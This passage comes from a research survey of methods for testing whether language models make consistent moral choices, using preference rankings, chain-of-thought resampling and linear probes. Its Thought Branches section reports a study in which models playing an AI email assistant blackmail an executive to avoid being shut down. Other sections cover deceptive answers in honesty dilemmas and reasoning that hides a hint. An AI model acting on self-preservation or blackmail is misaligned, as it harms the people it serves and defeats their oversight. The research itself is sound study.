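For the nurse's case, a researcher could follow the question about the dosing error with dilemmas about a friend who cheated in an exam and a relative who committed tax fraud. If, across runs of one fixed prompt, the model reliably answers "report" to the later dilemmas when it answers "report" to the first, it seems to keep a priority throughout a run. But the first answer may have created that priority. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, answers that researchers planted and attributed to the model strongly influenced GPT-4o's later choices. Planting the first answer here would show how much the later ones depend on it.

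### Choices after reasoning

First-token probabilities may not reflect the choices a model would make after thinking the pair through, which could be different and more orderly. Wasson and colleagues accept that this is an open question. Their method also excluded Claude models, which don't expose token probabilities. The two permitted numbers received at least 98% of the probability on average in every model, so non-answers were not a problem.

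For models that reason, Chawla and colleagues used the choice at the end of the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 14B and OLMo 3 7B still broke the strict rule in all four tasks, so reasoning does not guarantee a consistent ranking, at least in models of that size. The study did not run the same model with reasoning on and off, so it is unknown whether reasoning makes choices more consistent.

That comparison would take 25,200 replies per model, because the 21 pairs at six severity levels and in two orders make 252 prompts, each run 100 times. The tests would also have to allow for sampling error. A completely indifferent model's true probabilities meet the half-the-time standard, but its majorities in 100 runs would fall randomly and almost never form a ranking.

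### Decisiveness and logical conflict

Other tests of coherence ask for less than a full ranking. Libert and colleagues score decisiveness from a model's average rate $\bar{p}_j$ of taking an action at each of $J$ levels of stakes:

$$D = 1 - \frac{4}{J}\sum_j \bar{p}_j(1-\bar{p}_j)$$

The score is 1 if the model always makes the same choice at a given level and 0 if it splits evenly at every level. A 90:10 split at every level gives 0.64. The six models that scored below 0.20 in the data-policy scenario were as divided as a model whose split at every level is more even than about 72:28. Their choices may have varied within each wording or between wordings.

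A second score, for monotonicity, checks whether a model's rate moves in one direction as the stakes rise. Libert and colleagues present it as a counterpart of transitivity for single choices. Models did much better on this score, and only five of 27 combinations of model and scenario fell below 0.9. In one failure, GPT-5.4 recommended the upgrade to the elderly customer less often as the price rose, then more often again at the highest price.

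A model can also be decisive because it is rigid. In the data-policy scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a perfect decisiveness score, but it chose correctly in only about 72% of the control runs, where everyone involved favoured the same action. It kept disclosing details even after the legal team had said the documents contained errors. GPT-5.4 was indecisive in the original scenario but correct in every control run, so its divided answers probably didn't come from misunderstanding the situation. A real conflict between values or sensitivity to wording is more likely.

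In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) compare what replies assert as well as what they choose. They gave three small models four scenarios, such as whether to tell a dying woman with dementia that her husband is at the grocery store when he has died. For each scenario, they wrote three prompts each in the style of duty-based ethics, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. AI agents and human annotators translated the replies into modal logic, which has symbols for "obligatory", "permissible" and "forbidden". The researchers then looked for conflicts among the three replies for each scenario and theory.

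The clearest conflict came from a scenario about library funding. In one reply, Llama 3.1 8B described an even distribution of resources as an obligation, but in another it wrote that favouring busy branches could be justified. These statements contradict each other if the obligation has no exceptions.

The study's headline figure is a conflict rate of up to 78%. It refers to seven of nine pairs of replies, all about the dementia scenario with duty-based prompts. Counting the pairs in the study's tables gives conflicts in 9 of 36 pairs for duty-based prompts, 7 of 36 for utilitarian ones and 3 of 36 for virtue ethics. (The averages printed in the tables are higher for the last two, at 22% and about 14%, but the individual entries don't support them.)

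Even these counts may overstate how often the models contradict themselves. The prompts contain different arguments, although Nokhiz and colleagues describe them as differing only in framing. One dementia prompt calls the lie a violation of a universal duty, and another condemns telling the truth as rigid rule-following. A reply that takes up either point is responding to an argument. In one worked example, two replies are treated as conflicting because one says the right choice depends on motives and consequences and the other says it depends on weighing honesty against harm. Those claims differ in emphasis and could both be true. Each model also answered each prompt only once, so the study can't separate the effect of the prompt from run-to-run variation.

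The approach could still help with the nurse's case. Two replies might both recommend reporting, one because nurses must report every error and the other because this patient could have been harmed. Only the first principle would call for reporting an error that could never hurt anyone, so a follow-up question about such an error would show whether the model's choices follow its stated principles.

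### One ranking or several

These tests don't show what a model ought to do. The argument for a single ranking is strongest where people need to predict the model's answer. Two nurses with the same problem should arguably get the same advice, and a hospital with a reporting protocol needs a model that follows it every time. Wasson and colleagues suggest the 90% standard for such high-stakes settings. Libert and colleagues go further, arguing that any target for a model's values presupposes a coherent policy, because otherwise good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

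The argument for several rankings starts from disagreement among users. A *Nature* paper by researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities calls the variation in moral norms across cultures and areas of life the "problem of pluralism", according to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham. According to Wasson and colleagues, the paper argues that a model with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments in parallel. *Governing AI through character* objects to translating varied moral views into a score or an ordered list, which it calls moral compression, and whoever writes such a list also decides which disagreements can still have an effect.

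Both sides can agree that drawing a ranking at random is a poor way to respect disagreement. If 60% of users put honesty first and 40% put loyalty first, a model that draws its ranking in those proportions, regardless of the user, will match the user's priority only 52% of the time. Always putting honesty first would match it 60% of the time. Libert and colleagues cite a distinction by Sorensen and others between three kinds of pluralism. Two of them avoid random draws, because the model either sets out the range of reasonable views in a single reply or adopts the values that a user or institution asks for. A mixture of rankings describes the third kind, in which the model's answers match the distribution of views in a population.

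A model that adapts to its users would seem to mix several rankings in pooled data, but to follow a single ranking once the researcher fixes the user's stated values. The nurse could say at the start either that honesty matters most to her or that loyalty does. If the model then meets the 90% standard under each statement, with a different ranking for each, its ranking depends on the user's stated values. If its answers remain as divided as before, the nurse's stated values don't explain the division.

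## Finding where answers divide during written reasoning

If a model's answers to the nurse still vary when every run uses the same prompt, the runs differ in little except the text the model samples. When the model reasons in writing, the runs that end in "report" and those that end in "keep quiet" diverge at some point in the reasoning. Resampling, which means cutting a reply at a chosen point and generating the rest many times, can show where.

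### Why one chain of thought is not enough

A chain of thought that ends in "report" usually contains reasons for reporting, but one chain isn't enough to show that those reasons caused the answer, because the model could have written others. The same reasons might also appear in chains that recommend silence, or the model might have recommended reporting without them.

A model's certainty at the end of a reply can also mislead. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) describes a GPT-3.5 reply in which estimated confidence is about 40% at the first token and about 100% at the last. Looking for sentences that accompany an answer doesn't help much either. In one experiment in *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), a model decided whether to interview job candidates. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" accompanied a "no" 99%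 of the time but had almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier text had already determined it.

### The procedure

1. Run the prompt about 100 times and choose some base replies, including at least one for each answer.
2. Split each base reply into sentences, or into tokens for a finer picture.
3. Cut the reply after each sentence and let the model continue from there 100 times, at the same temperature as before.
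4. Record the answer at the end of each continuation, and plot the share of "report" against the position of the cut.
5. Look for sudden changes, and confirm them with a fresh set of continuations.

Here is an invented trace for the nurse's case:

| Last sentence before the cut | "Report" in 100 continuations |
|---|---|
| (None, only the prompt) | 50 |
| "The nurse is asking whether to report a colleague's dosing error." | 52 |
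| "Nobody was hurt, and the colleague has asked for silence." | 47 |
| "Honesty and loyalty both matter here." | 50 |
| "If this happens again, the next patient may not be so lucky." | 90 |
| "The hospital can only prevent that if it knows." | 94 |
| "I would advise the nurse to report the error." | 99 |

The rise from 50% to 90% is far too large to be chance. The smaller movements can be explained by chance, since two sets of 100 continuations with the same true rate of 50% differ by 14 points or more about once in 20 comparisons. The last step of the procedure matters because a reply of 50 sentences would contain two or three such false jumps on average.

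The researcher chose a reply that ends in "report", so the share in this trace has to climb from 50% to nearly 100% by the end. The plot shows where it climbs and whether it does so all at once.

A sentence that produces a jump in one trace may still account for little of the division across runs, because the model may rarely write it. The share of "report" answers before the sentence is an average of the shares after every sentence the model might write next, weighted by how likely the model is to write each one. Suppose that 45% of the continuations from the third sentence go on to mention a future patient, and that these end in "report" 90% of the time. For the average to be 50%, the others must end in "report" only about 17% of the time, so most of the division arises at this point. If only 5% of continuations mention a future patient, the others average 48%, and the sentence explains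 this reply's answer but hardly anything about why the model is divided. The 100 continuations from the third sentence already contain the alternatives, so checking this requires no extra runs.

### Forking-paths analysis

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues introduced this kind of analysis at the level of single tokens. They took GPT-3.5's most probable reply to a question as the base path. At each position, they considered up to ten tokens that the model might have written there with a probability of at least 5%, and generated 30 continuations from each. A second model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, extracted the final answers. The outcome distribution at position $t$ is

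$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t})\,o_{t,w}$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before that position and $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of answers if the next token is $w$.

To find sudden changes, the researchers measured how far $o_t$ had moved from the starting distribution and fitted a change-point model to the resulting curve. This model fits a separate straight line to each segment of the curve and estimates the number and location of the breaks between segments. They accepted a break if, given the data, at least one break was more than nine times as probable as none.

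By this test, the share of questions with a break ranged from 0% in a coin-flip puzzle to 63% in a task of joining the last letters of names. For questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it was 43%. In one question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common answer until the model wrote "Mia Sara" in its first step. Nearly all later continuations gave Mia Sara. Other breaks occurred at trivial tokens. In a problem about electricity costs, the most common answer was $3,528 or $504 depending on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

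The method needs a small change for dilemmas with two answers. If a model starts at 50% "report", then 90% and 10% are equally far from the start. If a reply swung from one to the other, the curve of distance from the start would look flat, and the change-point model would miss a large reversal. Applying the change-point model directly to the share of "report" is safer.

You often can't find where answers divide without generating continuations, just by looking for tokens where the model's next-token probabilities are widely spread. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) explains that the candidates may be near-synonyms, such as "company" and "company's", which lead to the same answer.

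### Reducing the cost

Resampling requires generating a lot of text. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues needed about a million tokens for each base path, and long chains of thought require more. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied mathematics solutions that averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Generating 100 continuations from every sentence of such a solution takes roughly 30 million tokens, if each continuation is about as long as the text it replaces.

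In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to reduce computation, using two small models and 100 MMLU questions. With 1,000 continuations at each position, the curves became smooth except at forks. Most of the jaggedness in smaller samples was therefore sampling noise, which fell with the square root of the number of continuations, as expected for independent draws.

This suggested a way to use fewer continuations. The method finds the change points, then averages the counts from neighbouring positions within each segment. When the researchers cut the reasoning at every fourth token, averaging made 5 continuations as accurate as 25 and 30 as accurate as about 100. With 100 continuations, averaging no longer helped.

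When cuts were 16 tokens apart instead of 4, the error near forks more than doubled, and at wider spacings the analysis in effect missed the forks. Smoothing also stopped helping at large forks, and it was slightly worse than the raw counts where the distribution shifted by 20 points or more, as it does in the nurse's trace, which jumps by 40. It therefore makes sense to cut the reply at about every fifth sentence, find the stretch where the share changes, and then resample at every sentence in that stretch without smoothing.

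Another way to save tokens is to stop the reasoning at each sentence and force an immediate answer. Bogdan and colleagues explain that this can misidentify where the outcome is settled. A model may need a certain step to reach its answer but write that step late in every run. Forced answers then change only when the step appears, even though the outcome was settled much earlier. In their data, calculations appeared most important when answers were forced, while full resampling gave more weight to sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step.

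Forced answers are still useful for tracking what a model would say if interrupted. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) used them in dilemmas where being honest has a downside, such as losing a raise by giving a teammate due credit. They compared equal numbers of replies that switched from honest to deceptive and from deceptive to honest. The forced answer stayed honest for longer stretches than it stayed deceptive, which the researchers interpret as a sign that deceptive answers are less stable.

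Their resampling result is weaker evidence for the same idea. They generated five chains of thought per dilemma and found that deceptive first answers changed on resampling much more often than honest ones. But in pairs of independent draws, "honest, then deceptive" and "deceptive, then honest" are equally common. If 80% of all answers are honest, a deceptive first answer must change four times as often as an honest one, whatever happens inside the model. For the same reason, the rarer answer in the nurse's case will look more fragile whenever the split is uneven.

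### Thought Branches: blackmail and self-preservation

Macar and colleagues used resampling to study a moral choice. In their scenario, adapted from research at Anthropic, a model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's email. Alex learns that an executive named Kyle will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that Kyle is having an affair. Some models then threaten to expose the affair, and their reasoning often contains sentences such as "My primary goal is survival". The researchers tested whether such sentences affect the decision.

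The researchers used four reasoning models: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, the Llama-based Nemotron Ultra, and DeepSeek R1. For each model, they collected 20 base traces that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labelled each sentence by function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, planning or self-preservation.

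The basic measure of a sentence's effect comes from *Thought Anchors*:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $A$ is the outcome when sentence $S_i$ is kept, and $A'$ is the outcome when the model writes a different sentence, $T_i$, in its place. The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ excludes replacements that mean nearly the same thing as $S_i$. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. If 45% of continuations mention a future patient, the measure for the nurse's fourth sentence compares 17% with 90% and is about 1.5.

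Models often restate an idea after losing it, which hides its effect. If the researcher removes the sentence about the next patient, the model may write "a future error could be serious" two sentences later, and the answer will hardly change. Macar and colleagues therefore introduced resilience. They resample from the sentence, look for the closest match in the new text and, if it is similar enough, resample again from there. The number of rounds before the idea stays away is its resilience. A second measure of importance, "counterfactual++", uses only continuations in which the idea never returns:

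$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A' \mid \forall j \ge i:\ T_j \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their importance on the second measure was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points from an even split between two outcomes. Planning sentences, such as a proposal to email Kyle about the affair, clearly had more effect. The categories had differed little on the basic measure, so the distinction emerged only once restatements were excluded.

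A labelling error probably doesn't explain the low score for self-preservation, because the instructions told GPT-4.1-mini to count a plan that stressed survival as self-preservation, which should have raised the score. But the result concerns only the sentences in the written reasoning. The emails about the wipe remain in the prompt whatever the model writes, so concern about shutdown could influence the choice without appearing in the reasoning. Macar and colleagues likewise call this a null finding about the text and leave open whether self-preservation plays a role inside the models.

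Planning sentences score highly partly because of how the measure works. A run that never contains anything like "threaten to expose Kyle's affair" is unlikely to end in blackmail, since the plan is nearly the same as the act. In the nurse's case, "I would advise reporting" could score highly for the same reason. A researcher who wants to know why the answers divide should score sentences that give reasons separately from sentences that state the choice.

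### Why handwritten sentences understate effects

A researcher could instead write a sentence about future patients, insert it into the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, which would take much less computation. Macar and colleagues tested this approach in the blackmail scenario and in a similar one about whistleblowing. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. They wrote some by hand and took others from different models or from the same model in a different context. For comparison, they resampled at the same point until the model itself wrote a sentence with the intended meaning.

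Sentences from outside the context had effects close to zero on average, while the model's own sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. In one trace, the researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this" after a remark about Kyle's passcode, and the model went on to discuss Kyle's keycard. The inserted sentence expressed doubt without specifying what was doubtful, whereas a sentence that the model produces at that point fits what it has just written.

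Handwritten and resampled sentences differed less in their immediate effects than in their final ones. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the plan in the text right after them in 65% of cases, and resampled sentences did so in 67%. So the models must often have returned to their original plan after a handwritten sentence, which a researcher who reads only the next few lines would miss.

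Resampled sentences can instead overstate an idea's effect. The researchers selected them by similarity to the intended meaning, so a sentence chosen because it expresses doubt may also contain a new plan, such as writing to the board. In the nurse's case, it would help to compare several of the model's own sentences about future patients, including some that mention nothing else.

### Divisions without a fork

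Some influences act at more than one point. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a small DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. They selected 40 questions where the hint worked and, for each one, a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted the first sentence of each chain of thought, then the first two sentences, and so on, into a prompt without the hint, and generated 100 continuations each time.

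The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually over the whole chain. Many small choices favored the hinted answer, and no single sentence contained the mistake. For example, the model wrote "Wait", which often introduces a correction, 30% less often when it had seen the hint.

A researcher could run the same transplant on model M, which reports 95% of the time under wording A and 5% under wording B, by pasting reasoning written under A into the prompt with wording B. If M reports more often as the pasted text gets longer, wording A affects the answer at least partly through the reasoning it produces. If the rate stays near 5% until the pasted text states a conclusion, wording B still outweighs the pasted reasons, and those reasons do little to explain M's answer under A.

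When there is no clear fork, resampling many replies a few times each may be more informative than resampling a few replies many times. In the job-candidate experiment, Macar and colleagues generated 500 chains of thought for each version of a résumé and resampled only once from each sentence. They grouped similar sentences and calculated each group's average effect on the share of "yes" answers. Sentences that called the candidate overqualified were among those that shifted answers most strongly towards "no". The same method would show whether, in the nurse's case, sentences about future patients or about trust between colleagues push the answer in a consistent direction across hundreds of replies.

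### Classifying the reasons in each cluster

A simpler analysis compares the reasons in replies that recommend reporting with those in replies that recommend silence. The researcher takes 50 replies from each cluster and deletes the first sentence that reveals the choice and everything after it, so that the judge can't infer reasons from the choice. The judge, a person or a model, then marks which reasons from a fixed list appear. Suppose patient safety appears in 90% of the "report" replies and 85% of the "silence" replies, while loyalty appears in 20% and 80%. Loyalty then distinguishes the clusters much more than safety does. Resampling from the sentences about loyalty would test whether they change the answer.

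*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) presents MoralLens, a scheme for labelling the reasons models give in self-driving-car dilemmas. The researchers read about 100 replies and listed 16 reasons. Eight concern outcomes, such as saving the most lives, and eight concern rules or duties, such as treating everyone equally. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled the replies of more than 50 models to 640 dilemmas. When checked against human labels, about 85% of its labels were correct, and it found about 86% of the labels the human had given.

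Models' reasons focused less on outcomes when they reasoned before deciding than when they explained a decision already made, averaging 0.05 rather than 0.23 on a scale from −1 (all duties) to 1 (all outcomes). Yet when they reasoned first, they more often made the choice that outcome-based reasons would favour, saving the larger group in 79% of uneven dilemmas compared with 64%. For the nurse's case, only reasons written before the answer should count, and specific labels such as "the colleague trusted the nurse" are better than broad ones such as "duty".

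Samway and colleagues also found that reasons given before the decision were more closely related to the choices than reasons given afterwards. They compared different models, and those that often mentioned the number of lives also tended to save the larger group. This doesn't show that a single model saves the larger group only in the runs where it mentions numbers, which would be needed to explain two peaks in its answers.

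The ethical theory a model names to explain its verdict is less stable than the verdict itself. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, models named the theory behind each verdict. Switching on reasoning changed the verdict in 1% to 9% of scenarios and the named theory in 9% to 19%. But the theory also varied across three identical runs in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode, so reasoning may account for only part of the change.

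Giving each reply one label can also hide changes within it. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had three models reason in four steps, and a judge model divided 100 points among five ethical theories at each step. The leading theory changed in 55% to 58% of transitions between steps. Many of these changes may result from near-ties, since the leading theory's average score at a step was only 24 to 29 points. If the leader were picked at random from two or three theories at each step, it would change in 50% or 67% of transitions, respectively.

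That study's check against human annotators is also weaker than it looks. The judge's scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.859 with the annotators' scores, where 1 means identical proportions. But a judge that gave each of the five theories 20 points would score 0.82 against a human who divided the points 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0.

### Reasoning or rhetoric

Classification fails if a model gives the same kind of reason whatever it decides. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, found something close to this. They collected more than 600 replies from 13 models to six classic dilemmas and had judge models place each reply on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to abstract principles such as universal rights. The judge models placed 86% of the replies in stages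 5 and 6, compared with about 20% in people, and the average stage hardly varied between dilemmas.

Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that models have learned the language of mature moral judgement without the underlying development. They also report that some models combined stage 5 or 6 reasons with choices typical of stages 3 and 4. This finding is doubtful, because Kohlberg's stages describe reasons rather than acts. In his best-known dilemma, a man might steal a drug for his dying wife because he fears blame or because he respects life. Reasons and choices were also fairly strongly associated across all models.

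The high stages may also reflect the judges. The researchers acknowledge that the judges' training may lead them to reward principled language, and did not check the labels against human ones. Three judge models agreed closely, but they could share this tendency. Either way, if nearly every reply appeals to abstract principles, the stage cannot distinguish replies that favour reporting from those that favour silence.

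Model judges do better with narrow questions. *MoReBench* (2025) had models judge whether replies met specific criteria written by moral philosophers, such as considering the AI's obligations to patients who will rely on it. On 7,176 such judgements, the best model matched an expert slightly better than a second expert did. A judge could still create a false difference between clusters if it recognises loyalty more easily in one than in the other, so a researcher should have people check a sample from each cluster.

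### Text that moves an answer and text that explains it

Even careful readers may be unable to tell from the reasoning which answer will follow. Yuan and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash chains of thought from a Gemma model, half of which ended in honesty and half in deception, and cut off the text before it revealed the decision. Gemini identified 97% of the honest endings but only 53% of the deceptive ones. Given these rates, its predictions of deception were right about 95% of the time, although Yuan and colleagues describe the 53% as no better than chance. Some deceptive decisions left clear signs in the text, but others followed what looked like a balanced list of pros and cons.

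Resampling can find an effect that readers miss, but it doesn't explain the effect. In the invented trace, the sentence about the next patient raises "report" to 90%, so it changes what the model writes afterwards. This doesn't show that the model responded to patient safety in particular, because any sentence favouring reporting might have had the same effect. To test this, the researcher can look among the continuations for a sentence that favours reporting on other grounds, such as a hospital rule. If that sentence also leads to 90%, the effect comes from favouring reporting, and the mention of safety is incidental. If it leads to only 60%, mentioning safety has an effect beyond favouring reporting.

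These tests require access to the model's actual reasoning and the ability to have the model continue from partway through it. According to *MoReBench*, closed models such as OpenAI's tend to show only a generated summary of their reasoning. Resampling from a summary would measure the effect of text the model never used, so most of this work relies on open models.

Resampling also cannot explain why the model mentions a future patient in 45% of continuations rather than in 10%. All the continuations started from the same words, so that proportion depends on how the network processes those words. The eventual decision may already be readable in the network's activations before the model has written any reasoning.

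## Reading moral conflict from a model's internal activations

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The activations for the nurse's prompt might show that the network represents honesty and loyalty as favouring different answers, or that one answer is already more likely when the written reasoning starts. Researchers usually look for this information with linear probes, which are easy to train but often misinterpreted.

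### Training and testing a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants a probe for loyalty. The researcher collects some texts in which loyalty is at stake and others in which it isn't, runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer, often for the last token. If $h$ is the list of activations for a text, the probe computes

$$P(y=1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

Here $y=1$ means that loyalty is at stake, $w$ gives each activation a weight, and $b$ sets the threshold. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to fit the labels and leaves the language model unchanged. The weights also define a direction, since moving the activations along $w$ raises the predicted probability of $y=1$ fastest.

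Studies often report a probe's AUROC (or AUC), the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A probe's accuracy on its training texts means very little. A small model may have 2,048 activations per token at each layer, so a probe can easily have more weights than training texts. It can then almost always sort those texts perfectly, even if the labels are random. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained classifiers of increasing size to predict a model's final answer from its activations before any written reasoning. Accuracy on the training items rose from 30% to 96%, but accuracy on new items stayed between 16% and 19%, about what guessing would achieve.

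The new items also have to be independent of the training items. Activations from the same chain of thought resemble one another, so *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests each probe only on chains from questions absent from its training data.

Moral probes need a neutral counterpart for each moral text, matched in length, structure and topic. Otherwise the probe may learn to recognise emotional or vivid writing. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) shows how much the choice of neutral text can matter. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes for six non-moral properties, such as tense and topic, and measured the cosine between their directions, which is 1 if two directions coincide and 0 if they are unrelated. The average cosine was 0.01 when each property had its own matched texts. It was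 0.53 when all six shared one set of neutral statements, because every probe had partly learned the same difference between those statements and everything else.

The researcher should also test the probe on wordings that did not appear in training. If most of the loyalty texts contain the word "colleague", a probe can do well just by detecting that word.

Another control is to shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. Performance on new texts should fall to chance, and if it doesn't, the probe can score well without the intended information. In one of Han and colleagues' experiments, a probe trained on shuffled labels still had 43% accuracy, instead of the expected 33%, at predicting which answer option the model would mention next. The models tended to discuss the options in order, which made some labels more common than others.

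Even a probe that passes these checks may respond to a related property. *Value Entanglement* (2026) found that the directions for moral, grammatical and economic value overlapped in many models. A probe for moral goodness might therefore also respond to good grammar.

### Disagreement between two probes

If a model's answers to the nurse's case are divided because rules favour one answer and consequences another, a probe for rules might disagree with a probe for consequences. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) tested whether such disagreement predicts divided answers.

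Researchers used ETHICS, a collection of short scenarios grouped into deontology (rules and duties), utilitarianism (consequences), virtue, justice and commonsense morality. They trained separate probes for each framework in six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. In Llama-3.3-70B, the virtue probe was about 95% accurate and the utilitarianism probe about 84%.

The probes were less accurate on each other's scenarios. The deontology probe was 67% accurate on virtue scenarios, and the commonsense probe was 51% accurate on justice scenarios, which is close to guessing. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models do not reduce ethics to a single scale from good to bad. But the question also differed between frameworks. The virtue question, for example, is whether a behaviour shows a certain trait, while the justice question is whether a scenario is just. A probe could fail on another framework's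 scenarios just because the task is different.

To measure conflict, the researchers gave each scenario to the deontology and utilitarianism probes, which produced the probabilities $p_d$ and $p_u$. The conflict score is

$$C = |p_d - p_u| \times \min(c_d, c_u), \qquad c = 2\,|p - 0.5|$$

where $c$ is a probe's confidence. A few invented cases show how it behaves:

| Deontology probe | Utilitarianism probe | Conflict score |
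|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.81 |
| 95% | 55% | 0.04 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.04 |
| 99% | 75% | 0.12 |

The score is high only if the probes disagree and both are confident. When they agree, it can still be above zero, as the last row shows, but it can't exceed 0.125.

The researchers computed the score from activations 90% of the way through the network. They selected scenarios from the top and bottom quarters of scores, sampled ten replies to each at a temperature of 1.2, and calculated the entropy of the choices. Entropy was higher for the high-conflict scenarios in all three models they report.

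| Model | Scenarios analysed | Correlation of conflict score with entropy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62 | 0.36 | 0.12 to 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 200 | 0.29 | 0.16 to 0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62 | 0.32 | 0.07 to 0.53 |

The conflict score accounts for 8% to 13% of the variation in entropy, based on the squared correlations. Leaving out the middle half of the scenarios makes this figure higher than it would be over the full range, while sampling only ten replies lowers it because entropy estimates from so few replies are noisy.

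The sample for Mistral and Llama also shrank from 200 scenarios per model to 62 after the researchers removed those without valid choices. They report that fewer than 5% of replies lacked a clear choice, so it is unclear why they lost so many scenarios.

### What the probes may be reading

Xu and colleagues warn that the difficulty of the scenarios might explain the correlation. Complicated or ambiguous scenarios could make the probes disagree and, independently, make the answers vary. A partial correlation estimates what remains after accounting for difficulty:

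$$r_{CH\cdot D} = \frac{r_{CH} - r_{CD}\,r_{HD}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{CD}^2)(1-r_{HD}^2)}}$$

Here $C$ is the conflict score, $H$ the entropy and $D$ a measure of difficulty. If $D$ correlated at 0.6 with both $C$ and $H$, the expected correlation between $C$ and $H$ would be $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, as large as the strongest one observed. The researchers have not yet run this analysis. They suggest measuring difficulty by how improbable the text is under the model and by how close the scores of the two answers are.

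More seriously, when they rephrased test scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions for the two versions correlated only weakly. The probes therefore depend partly on the phrasing of ETHICS, so the conflict score for the nurse's case could change between wordings A and B even if the model represented the same moral considerations under both.

A third check suggests that the probes had partly learned the position of the answers. Steering the model along the probes' directions changed its preference between options A and B but did not make its moral judgements more accurate. (The next section explains such tests.)

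How the researchers labelled the scenarios could contribute to this. They trained the utilitarianism probe to predict whether the more pleasant of two scenarios was in position A or B, and the deontology probe on prompts about whether a single scenario should occur. So a high probability from one probe and a low probability from the other doesn't necessarily mean that duty and consequences favour different actions.

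The confidence term also does not reliably filter out meaningless predictions, because the probes stayed highly confident on other frameworks' scenarios even when they were wrong. The score depends somewhat on the training sample. When the researchers retrained the Llama probes on resampled data, the new scores correlated with one another at about 0.76, but the sets of lowest-scoring scenarios overlapped by only 29%.

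The correlation appeared in three model families, so it is probably real, but it is weak evidence that competing moral considerations cause divided answers. A better test would train both probes to answer the same kind of question. The researcher could write many cases about whether to disclose something, covering every combination of honesty and loyalty favouring or opposing disclosure. One probe would predict whether honesty favours disclosure, and the other whether loyalty does. After checking both probes on new wordings, the researcher could apply them to the nurse's case. If the relative strength of the two considerations explains M's answers, the balance between the probes should shift between wordings A and B for M but stay the same for N.

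### Directions for moral foundations

Reblitz-Richardson's main experiment examines how several moral probes relate to one another. It covers the six concerns of moral foundations theory: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 40 pairs of sentences, each made up of a moral sentence and a matched neutral one. The experiment used 32 of the 40 pairs for training and 8 for testing.

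The three models come from the OLMo family and are small, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions or give advice.

Each probe detected its moral foundation almost perfectly. In the smallest model, the average cosine between the six probes' directions was about 0.26, or an angle of about 75 degrees, so the directions are clearly distinct but share a common component. The directions for non-moral properties had an average cosine of only 0.01. The common component may be something other than morality, such as emotional charge. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this and proposes a further control with emotional but non-moral sentences.

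The study also tested the theory's division of the foundations into those that protect individuals (care, fairness and liberty) and those that bind groups together (loyalty, authority and sanctity). The directions did not cluster this way. But there are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.10, and the test could not have produced a significant result.

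### How dilemmas relate to their foundations

The six foundations form 15 pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 20 dilemmas for each pair, with a neutral counterpart for every dilemma. In a conflict between care and authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. For each pair of foundations, Reblitz-Richardson trained a new probe to tell the dilemmas from their neutral counterparts, then measured how much of its direction is a combination of the two foundation directions:

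$$S = \left\| \text{proj}_{\,\text{span}(\hat{w}_A,\,\hat{w}_B)}\; \hat{w}_{\text{dilemma}} \right\|^2$$

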